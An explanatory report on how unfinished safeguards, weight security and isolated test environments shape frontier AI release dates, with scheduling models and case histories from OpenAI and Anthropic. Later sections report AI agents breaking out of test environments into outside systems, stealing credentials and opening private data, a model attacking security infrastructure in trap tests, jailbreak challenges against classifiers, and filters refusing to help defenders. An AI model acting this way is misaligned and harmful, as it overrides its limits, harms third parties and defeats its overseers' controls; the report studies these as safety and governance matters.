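# Safeguard readiness as a constraint on when AI models are released

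## What has to be ready before an AI model is released, and who decides that it is?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build such models, test new ones for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. They have also promised to have certain protections working before they train a sufficiently dangerous model further, let their own staff use it or offer it to the public. Each company makes these promises in a safety framework, a published policy that links stated levels of dangerous ability (capability thresholds) to the safeguards each level requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy.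 Laws in California and the European Union now require the largest developers to document how they manage the same risks.

If a company has promised that a safeguard will work before a model is released, and engineers have not finished it, the company has to either delay the release or find an alternative, such as releasing the model more narrowly or revising the promise.

### From pretraining to general release

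A model first learns from a very large body of data in pretraining, the largest stage of training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of checks, and the training process rewards good results. Many of these tasks come with tools, so a model in RL may already be running code. Employees then begin to use the model for their own work. In a restricted release, selected outsiders get access, or the public gets a version with some capabilities withheld. General release opens the model to ordinary customers. The stages overlap, and a company may prepare one version for release while it trains the next.

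Developers can set a requirement for any move from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement from November 2026, groups the stages into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model advances. Each stage has different protections because the dangers are different. During research, OpenAI cannot yet count on the model to behave well, so it relies mostly on isolation and trains frontier models without live internet access. Internal deployment removes much of that isolation. Employees can then give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the same statement from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. After external deployment, people outside OpenAI use the model, and some of them are malicious.

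A requirement can also apply partway through a stage. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The frameworks cover pretraining least. Google DeepMind checks for new capabilities after a round of post-training, while OpenAI's framework covers a partly trained model only if forecasts point to a severe risk before release.

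### The three kinds of prerequisite

Deployment safeguards are protections around a model in use. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, limiting who gets access, and running classifiers, which are smaller models that flag or block dangerous requests and answers. For the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic built classifiers that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trained them on harmful and harmless synthetic examples. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are attack methods that consistently get past the protections and extract long chains of instructions. They are not meant to block single available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Whether such a classifier is ready depends on how many jailbreaks it stops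 and how many legitimate questions it blocks, and a stricter filter increases both.

Security upgrades protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and the computers on which the company trains and tests the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards around it. Among the more than 100 security controls that Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4 are egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the secure environment. Because the weights are so large, these limits make them slow to steal. A one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to copy at one megabyte per second, which gives defenders time to notice. In 2025 Anthropic called its version preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time. It also had to learn how data ordinarily flowed out of its systems, which is the kind of preparation that is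 easy to underestimate in a schedule.

Evaluation infrastructure consists of the tests, testers, computing power and isolated environments that a developer needs to find out what a model can and will do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of how well Astra, then unreleased, could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent on the existing test, ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the material might have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

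A model that can do this needs to be tested in an isolated environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a different hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The following month, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed isolated testing environments among the new conditions for work on Astra. Such an environment is both a security upgrade and evaluation infrastructure, and until it exists the company can't train the model safely or evaluate it.

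The prerequisites also draw on the same supply of computing power as the product. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute (the computing power that runs the model) being monitored.

### What happens at a capability threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases a risk that already exists. In biology, for example, it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of risk. In cybersecurity, a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown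 flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.

Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests with cut-off scores fixed in advance and collect the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, and the evidence of how well they work. The safeguards pass if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI attaches no general number to that phrase, so someone has to judge whether the safeguards are ready. Work on safeguards should start earlier, as soon as a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

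Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines Critical Capability Levels for misuse and for machine-learning research. The research levels cover models that greatly speed up or automate AI development. A model triggers an alert threshold before it is expected to reach a Critical Capability Level, and the company then draws up a response plan. A model that has reached the level needs a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The table shows what the two companies require and when.

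| Threshold | During further training | For internal use | For external release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Security controls | Security controls | Also safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | Security controls | Also safeguards against unauthorized action by the model, if the use is large-scale | Also safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI: Critical, any area | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate standards; safeguards during development | The same | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk |
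| Google DeepMind: misuse | Security for the weights | Security for the weights | Also deployment safeguards and a safety case |
| Google DeepMind: machine-learning research | Security for the weights | Also deployment safeguards and a safety case, if the use is high-risk | The same, for every external release |

OpenAI's Critical row is the strictest because, read literally, it makes the absence of a written standard enough to stop development. OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, in cybersecurity, on September 1, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had already reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the top thresholds.

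Google DeepMind gives itself more discretion. It recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from the research institute RAND, but it may also proceed if it judges its existing security adequate. It could do so, for example, because its security matches what other developers apply to similar models, so weak security at those developers can lower the standard Google DeepMind has to meet.

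Both frameworks allow a restricted release. OpenAI counts limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard, and Google DeepMind may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk deployment to a small number of trusted testers. A company can therefore be ready to serve a few hundred users before it has finished the classifier it needs for the general public.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of the three, has changed the most. Under the version in force in May 2025, a model had to meet ASL-3, a higher standard for both deployment and security, if it reached a threshold or if Anthropic could not yet show that it was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined that the model needed it.

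In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, and version 3.3 took effect in May. According to the public change log (Anthropic, 2026), the new policy includes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all the company's deployed models. The policy still has capability thresholds. Version 3.1 clarified the one for AI research, which concerns AI that doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities (doubling researchers' productivity does not count), and version 3.3 revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.1 also states that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy does not require it, but this clause does not oblige the company to pause.

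### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee drawn from across the company, makes the assessment. It reads the two reports and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, receives the recommendation and makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. That person is also responsible for resourcing the safeguard work. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and only the board can reverse them.

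OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal-compliance document of May 2026, rules out deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It adds a role in Europe for the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and otherwise refers back to the same rules on who decides.

Google DeepMind's framework says that a model that has reached a threshold can be released externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, but it doesn't name who that is. The governance section is one short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the new version better overall but called this section thin, and objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability. The criticism seems fair,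 because the text doesn't specify whether the function is a person or a committee, or whether it could hold a release against the wishes of Google's management.

Anthropic's change log describes the role of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the company's board. Since April 2026, the trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings. The change log mentions no power for the trust or any staff member to block a release, and it does not name the official who gives final approval. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, as they can at OpenAI.

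Below the chief executive and the board, OpenAI's rules give nobody the right to refuse a release, and the other two companies' texts don't identify anyone who has it. OpenAI staff do have one narrower power, to pause a training run or a test in progress, but it doesn't extend to launches. Under the monitoring rules of August 2026, a highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

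### An unfinished protection or a badly behaved model

A release can also stop because of how the model itself behaves in tests. A readiness requirement, by contrast, goes unmet when the protections around the model are incomplete, such as when the classifier lets too many jailbreaks through or the test environment still has a path to the internet. OpenAI tested its models' behavior by setting traps in simulated hacking tasks, to see whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to in 56 percent of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Had Astra behaved like Sol, the direct remedy would have been more training, and it is much harder to predict when that will succeed than when a team will finish a monitor.

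Safeguards are not always clearly separate from the model itself. Engineers train refusals into the model, and OpenAI accepts either good conduct or reliable oversight as grounds for calling a model safe enough, so a strong monitor can make up for some doubt about the model. Public statements may not distinguish between the two. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which could mean either that a protection was missing or that a test result was bad.

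This difference matters for studying whether the people who build safeguards influence release dates, because they know what is missing from an unfinished safeguard and roughly how long it will take to complete. Suppose they say a classifier needs two more weeks, and the model comes out two weeks late. Their estimate may have caused the delay, which would mean they had leverage, since executives would otherwise have released the model sooner. Or executives may already have chosen the later date, because they lacked computing power or for commercial reasons, and used the classifier as a pretext.

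## When does an unfinished safeguard actually change the release date?

A classifier that is two weeks late delays a release by two weeks only if everything else is ready. If the company is also short of computing capacity to serve customers, a late classifier may not change the launch date. Project planners have a standard way to work this out, the critical path method, which Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, developed for engineering projects at the chemical company DuPont.

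The method divides a project into jobs, gives each one a duration and records which jobs have to finish before others can start. A job can start once the slowest of the jobs it depends on has finished. Working forward from the first job to the last gives the earliest date on which the project can end. For a model release that needs five kinds of work, the last step of the calculation is:

T = max(model, safeguards, security, evaluations, commercial readiness)

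Here T is the release date, and each term in the brackets is the date one piece of work finishes. Commercial readiness means having the product and the computing capacity to run it for customers.

Slack is how long a task can be delayed without delaying the release. *Ten Best Practices*, a summary of scheduling advice from the US Government Accountability Office, also calls this total float. A task with no slack is a binding constraint, so finishing it a day later delays the release by a day.

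### A worked schedule

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the security upgrades are already in place and the other four tasks finish as follows.

| Task | Finishes on | Slack | Release date if this task alone had been done early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Day 60 | 15 days | Day 75 |
| Product and computing capacity | Day 65 | 10 days | Day 75 |
| Evaluations | Day 70 | 5 days | Day 75 |
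| Safeguards | Day 75 | None | Day 70 |

The release falls on day 75. The safeguards account for only five days of delay, because the evaluations would have held the release until day 70 anyway. Someone who knows only that the model was finished on day 60 might blame the safeguards for all 15 days. Finishing the evaluations sooner would not have moved the release, since the company would still have been waiting for the safeguards. If both had been done early, the release would have come on day 65. The company could therefore truthfully say that safety work delayed the release by ten days, even though speeding up either task alone would have saved five days at most.

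The slack in the table is accurate only if the tasks run independently, but safeguard work often depends on the model. Engineers tune a classifier on the model's own answers, and testers need something close to the final version to attack. Suppose the last 15 days of safeguard work can start only when the model is finished. Then the model has no slack either. If it slips from day 60 to day 63, the safeguards and the release both slip to day 78. An outsider would see late safeguards, although the model caused the three-day delay.

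In its full schedule guide, GAO warns managers that an important activity is not necessarily a critical one, and that a mundane activity such as staff training can delay a whole program. Similarly, a classifier may be a model's most important safeguard and still have a month of slack, while moving a test suite to a new cluster delays the release.

### Adding staff

Suppose the company in the example moves more engineers onto the safeguards. If they finish on day 72, the release moves up to day 72. If they finish on day 70, the release moves up to day 70, and the safeguards and evaluations are both binding. If they finish on day 66, the release still comes on day 70, because the evaluations take until then.

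The time saved also depends on where the engineers come from. If they come from the evaluation team, the safeguards might be finished on day 70 while the evaluations slip to day 73. The company then releases on day 73 and gains two days instead of five.

Adding staff can shorten the work only up to a point. Kelley and Walker gave every job a "crash duration", the shortest time anyone could do it in, and assumed that the job costs more as managers shorten it toward that limit. They also noted that a job might have enough work for ten people but enough room for only five. Safeguard work can have a similar limit, because testers can't check a repair until engineers have made it, however many engineers there are.

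### Waiting as a choice

The formula for T treats the safeguards as a requirement that nobody can waive. In practice, an executive may find a way to release on day 70 without them. The executive then weighs a five-day delay against the benefit of having the safeguards. The days before day 70 don't count, because the model could not have been released then anyway. While a safeguard has slack, keeping the promise doesn't delay the release.

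Executives who weigh only costs to the company will wait n days if

n × daily cost of delay < expected loss avoided by waiting

The expected loss avoided by waiting is the reduction in the probability of a serious incident, multiplied by what the incident would cost the company. To continue the invented example, suppose each day of delay costs $4 million, so five days cost $20 million. Suppose also that an incident would cost $2 billion and that the finished safeguards lower its probability from 3 percent to 1 percent. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of $40 million, so the company would accept the five-day delay, or any delay shorter than ten days.

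Now suppose a rival will launch on day 72, and launching second would cost the company another $30 million in lost customers. Waiting now costs $50 million, so executives who follow the condition release on day 70. A legal penalty can reverse that decision, but only if they expect someone to enforce it.

| Situation | Cost of waiting five days | Expected loss avoided | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
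| No rival, no penalty | $20 million | $40 million | Wait |
| Rival launches on day 72 | $50 million | $40 million | Release on day 70 |
| Same rival, and a 25% chance of a $100 million fine for releasing early | $50 million | $65 million | Wait |
| Same rival, and a 5% chance of the same fine | $50 million | $45 million | Release on day 70 |

The result is very sensitive to the probabilities, which nobody can measure well. With no rival and no fine, the company waits only if the safeguards lower the probability of an incident by more than one percentage point. The engineers who build the safeguards are often best placed to estimate that reduction, so executives depend on them to estimate both the benefit of waiting and the number of days it would take.

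The condition also leaves out harm the company would not have to pay for. If the incident did $10 billion of damage in total, waiting would avoid an expected $200 million of it, enough to justify nearly 50 days at the same daily cost. But customers also lose something while they wait. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) modeled a software company that can fix bugs after release, and found that a monopolist releases with fewer bugs but later than would be best for society. With two competing firms, the one whose product is worth more to customers releases earlier than the monopolist would, and with more bugs.

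*Sell First, Fix Later* attributes early software releases partly to the fact that a patch costs about the same to develop however many customers receive it. A vendor in a larger market therefore has more reason to sell early and repair later. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can similarly update a classifier after launch, so that kind of safeguard is tempting to postpone. Security for the weights is different because a patch can't recover a stolen copy.

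### Why safeguard work is hard to schedule

Building a classifier may take a fairly predictable amount of time, but testing it does not, because each test can reveal a new way around the safeguards that engineers then have to close and test again. The finish date therefore depends partly on when the developer decides it has tested enough. For Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that its protections still stopped them, and began a new round of red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) with its latest internal attackers. That round was still under way on September 1, 2026, when the company announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

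Software engineers have studied a simpler version of this decision. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, use a standard model in which testing finds many faults at first and then fewer and fewer. Testing is worth continuing for another hour as long as the faults it is likely to find would cost more to fix after release than the hour and the repairs cost now. The best release time is

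t* = (1/b) × ln[ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃]

where a is the expected total number of faults, b is the rate at which testing finds them, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of fixing a fault before and after release, and c₃ is the cost of testing per unit of time. More faults or costlier failures in use push the date back, and more expensive testing brings it forward.

Developers have to estimate a and b while testing is still going on, which makes the formula harder to rely on. Nagaraju and Fiondella replayed the record of one program with 397 faults, updating the estimates as each batch of data came in. They assumed that a fix cost $100 before release and $15,000 after. Releasing the first time the formula indicated it would have cost about 21 percent more than releasing on the best date in hindsight. Waiting until the formula had indicated release at 42 successive checks brought the excess below 1 percent. This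 is a single data set, and the calculation assumes that testing eventually found every fault. Attackers also search for jailbreaks on purpose, which makes the number left to find even harder to estimate. Still, the result is a reason to distrust the first test report that shows a safeguard is ready.

Engineers also have to tune classifiers to reduce false alarms, though a company can finish sooner by accepting more of them. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch and planned to adjust them afterwards. It warned that they might interrupt tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity, especially long-running agent tasks. Filters may also block defenders. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model while dealing with the July attack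 because Anthropic's models had refused to help.

Security upgrades raise a different problem, because work is already running on the old systems. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload to decide which could resume. Some needed further changes first, and on August 18 a significant number were still waiting to move to the new environments. A planner can't know how long such a migration will take until someone has reviewed each workload. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first, which should help it finish the safeguards sooner but prolongs the delay for other research.

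A finished safeguard can slow other tasks. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 percent overhead, so a test that would have occupied a cluster for ten days takes about twelve unless the company finds more hardware. That delay appears under evaluations in the schedule, although monitoring caused it.

When a release depends on several tasks, uncertainty about each one makes the likely release date later than the schedule suggests. If four tasks each have an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, and the chances are independent, the chance that all four finish on time is only 41 percent. One late task delays the release, while an early task saves no time unless the others also finish early. GAO illustrates the effect with a schedule for building a house. Adding up the most likely durations gave a completion date of February 10. When GAO replaced each duration with a range and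 simulated the project thousands of times, the house had about a 7 percent chance of being finished by February 10 and an even chance by February 25.

The estimates may be biased. GAO says that planners often base a task's duration on the time available instead of the work required, and that this usually makes the estimate too short. Staff may also withhold a pessimistic estimate if they fear being punished by someone in authority, so GAO advises interviewing them without their bosses present. A safeguard team that already knows the launch date is under the same pressure, so if its work overruns, the reason may just be that the team set its first estimate to fit that date.

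### The unpublished original date

The delay caused by a safeguard is the time between when the model would otherwise have been released and when it actually was. To estimate the earlier date, a company's managers can start from a baseline schedule, the agreed plan against which GAO advises them to track progress, but outsiders rarely see one.

Astra is a good example because OpenAI was unusually open about the delay. On August 7, 2026, the company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On September 1, a spokesperson told reporters that the release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks", according to Forlini. The spokesperson explained that everything had stopped after the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI had then taken extra time to make sure the launch was safe. OpenAI did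 not give the original release date or say how many weeks each reason accounted for.

OpenAI stopped some RL training for two weeks, but outsiders can't tell whether that delayed the release by two weeks or not at all without knowing how the tasks depended on one another. In the invented schedule, a 14-day pause would move the model's completion from day 60 to day 74. The release would still fall on day 75 if the safeguard work could proceed without the model, but would move to day 89 if the last 15 days of that work needed the finished model.

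Even with a published launch date, an outsider couldn't be sure that an unfinished safeguard had delayed a model, because the company might have missed the date anyway. GAO's 2009 analysis of the construction schedule for a veterans' hospital in Las Vegas, due by August 29, 2011, put the chance of finishing even by October 20 below 1 percent. The government accepted the building on December 14, after problems with the steel and changes to the equipment. If a safety inspection had also run late that autumn, people could easily have blamed it for the whole delay. To avoid that mistake with an AI model, an outsider would need to know when the other tasks finished as well as the original launch date.

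## When did Anthropic's releases and training wait for safeguards?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic tied the timing of its work to safeguards at least four times. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 with protections prepared before it knew whether the model needed them. In 2026 it kept Claude Mythos, a model skilled at exploiting software flaws, from general release for up to four months. That summer it suspended some tests and training after its models broke into outside computer systems, and in the autumn it postponed pretraining its next model. Nearly all the dates come from Anthropic, so it matters in each case which ones outsiders could have observed.

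### Preparing for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic began preparing stronger protections after it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was well below the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use such weapons. But it had improved somewhat on test tasks related to biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic then decided to apply the protections to its next most advanced model, whether or not tests showed that the model needed them. The company wanted to have them working before its policy required them, and to start finding their faults early.

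The ASL-3 standard for deployment required protections that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, but it set no measurable threshold. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it could not set a numerical target because nobody has solid statistics on how likely AI is to help someone build a weapon covered by the standard. Instead, it identified the most likely routes to a weapon and aimed to put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that the policy could be read more strictly, as requiring it to block every route or stop every attack. Under that reading, the safeguards could hardly have been ready in May 2025, so the schedule depended on how Anthropic interpreted the policy as well as on engineering.

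Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because it assumed that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It trained the classifiers on synthetic examples of prohibited uses of the model, acceptable uses close to dangerous ones, and plainly harmless uses. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, but the company was considering extending them to other kinds of weapons.

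A second set of classifiers read conversations afterwards. They couldn't stop an answer, but they could detect that someone had found a jailbreak, and they could be larger and slower because no customer was waiting for them. Anthropic also hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It exempted some customers from the real-time classifiers after checking their organizations and security by hand. It expected to fix many newly found weaknesses within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, though more fundamental flaws might take weeks or months. Because it could make repairs after launch, Anthropic could accept a first version that it said would "almost certainly not be perfect".

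Before Opus 4 launched, Anthropic ran a bug bounty on the new classifiers with HackerOne, a company that organizes rewards for finding security flaws. Participants earned between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality and how many questions it worked on. They tested the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so testing didn't have to wait for Opus 4. When Opus 4 came out, Anthropic continued the bounty on the new model.

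The ASL-3 security standard was meant to keep capable criminal groups and other non-state attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic limited outbound traffic, required two people to authorize access to the weights, and allowed only approved software to run on certain machines. Its security systems could block traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggested that someone was copying a model. The traffic limits were still preliminary when Opus 4 launched, so Anthropic evidently didn't require final limits before release.

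### How well the classifiers had been tested

The most detailed test results come from a public challenge that Anthropic held on earlier classifiers. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automatic or human grader checked their answers against a fixed list of points and told them how they were doing. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four managed all eight. Each of the four took at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. They spent at least three hours on the last question alone. A real attacker would have no feedback from a grader, so the same attack would probably take longer.

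In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak that produced answers to most of the questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

Anthropic also argued that successful jailbreaks made the answers worse. Averaged over the eight questions in the challenge, jailbroken answers scored 4.8 points for specific technical details, and answers from a model that didn't refuse scored 7.0. This comparison is weak because attackers moved on as soon as they had enough points to pass, which Anthropic acknowledged probably explained much of the gap. On the second question, the jailbroken answers scored higher, at 4.8 against 4.4.

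The challenge results are also hard to apply to Opus 4. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, and the company warned that they might be less robust as a result. The challenge was about chemical weapons, while the Opus 4 classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic tested near-final versions with its own staff and outside partners. Those tests and the bounty found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had a remedy for each.

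### Did the Opus 4 launch wait?

Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a postponed launch, but Anthropic had not finished evaluating Opus 4 in May 2025. The model had done clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic still couldn't say whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and explained that such judgments take longer as models get closer to it.

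Under the policy then in force, that uncertainty was enough to require ASL-3. Without the new protections, Anthropic would have had to finish the evaluation and get a reassuring result before launching Opus 4. Because it had prepared the protections early, it only had to establish before launch that the model did not need ASL-4, the next standard up, and could determine afterward whether it needed ASL-3. Anthropic kept open the possibility of removing the protections if the result was reassuring.

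The protections seem to have been ready for the launch, and they may have allowed Opus 4 to come out sooner. Anthropic didn't publish when they were finished, so how close they came to delaying the release is unknown. Anthropic also didn't have to show what it would have done if the classifiers had needed another month. It had some control over the requirement as well as the work of meeting it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had updated its policy on May 14, shortly before the release.

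Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some models.

### Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic claims to have held back its Mythos models when it could have sold them. On October 21, 2026, Amodei answered a critic on X with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially and made AI safer. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when stronger cybersecurity safeguards were in place. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei estimated that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month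 model lead".

The four months are an upper limit on the delay from safeguards. If testing and preparing the product would have taken until April anyway, the safeguards added about two months.

The February date relies on Amodei's statement, but outsiders knew the model existed from April, when Anthropic announced a restricted preview. Eido Askayo's *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a personal blog post, describes how the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its code repositories. According to the post, Anthropic extended the program, called Glasswing, on June 2 to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. A model that can do useful work for outside companies is at least close to finished, so it is plausible that something other than the model itself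 was delaying general release. That could have been a missing safeguard, but it could also have been limited computing capacity, since serving a few hundred organizations takes much less capacity than serving the public.

Restricting access to Mythos was useful in itself because it gave defenders time to look for flaws in their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. But by October, Constantin notes, Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. An unauthorized group also got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches.

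Amodei's condition for ending the hold was stronger cyber safeguards, but it didn't specify how strong they had to be. In June, Anthropic released the new model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different safeguards for each.

Soon after its June launch, Fable 5 went out of service for about 18 days, so customers got uninterrupted access later than the launch date suggests. The interruption alone doesn't show that a safeguard was unfinished, because a technical fault or a government order can also take a model offline.

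### The pauses of summer 2026

In the summer, Anthropic stopped work that was already under way. Some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed that incident in July and, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, another case in early September.

The most detailed description comes from the documents that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated news report, says that four models escaped from their test environments and reached real systems, in sessions lasting from 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic and an outside partner were running the tests, and someone had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. While working on an impossible task, one early model found a stored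 password, used it to become an administrator on another organization's system, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened a person's private data.

NDTV calls these four failures previously undisclosed, but some or all of them may be events Anthropic had described earlier, since those involved three companies and one later case, which also makes four.

Anthropic told investors that it had notified everyone affected and had found no sign that the models were trying to evade human oversight or work together. It then suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations it normally ran before a release and paused its riskier RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks. In a post on August 31, the company said the RL pause had lasted several weeks.

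The missing safeguard was a properly isolated place to test, as it was for OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. NDTV did not report any test that the environments had to pass before work resumed, or any model whose release was delayed as a result. Suspending an evaluation can delay a launch if the company insists on having the result first; otherwise, the model comes out on schedule after less testing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, according to Tech Trenches, so the pauses did not stop all new releases that season.

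### Four delays announced on one day

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published an essay announcing several delays. Some coverage did not distinguish them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model, but the six weeks apply to pretraining. The essay passage that Johnson quotes describes two further delays with no stated length. The table lists the delays separately, along with a waiting period that Anthropic is trying out.

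| What has to wait | For how long | What it is waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 | Better security for the weights and better alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | No end date | Misuse classifiers that are good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Not stated | Further testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
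| Use of a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training ends | A fixed period in which researchers can study the model |

Only the first three depend on whether engineers have finished something. The last ends after 14 days whatever the researchers find, although Anthropic may lengthen it later. Once the company has cleared the model for internal use, staff can still use it for security and safety research during that time.

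In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's measures as first steps toward rules he would like to see in law, and says Anthropic hopes to "formalize" them over time. For now, Anthropic can presumably change the measures as easily as it adopted them.

### The pretraining delay

It is unusual for a safeguard to delay pretraining, because the frameworks described earlier concentrate on later stages. But both of the stated reasons make sense. The weights are worth stealing well before a model is ready for customers, so they have to be protected during training. Alignment, or getting a model to behave as its developers intend, depends partly on the pretraining data, which the company can't change after the run without paying for another one.

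Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up computing clusters with very restricted access for training and running its most sensitive models. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is replacing other companies' software with its own. It is also reworking its RL environments and pretraining data. Before using major algorithm changes in training, it checks whether they would make a model less safe or harder to monitor. The 18,000 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues would have helped someone steal a model.

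Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued while Anthropic postponed its largest training job. So the company kept doing some of the work that makes later models better.

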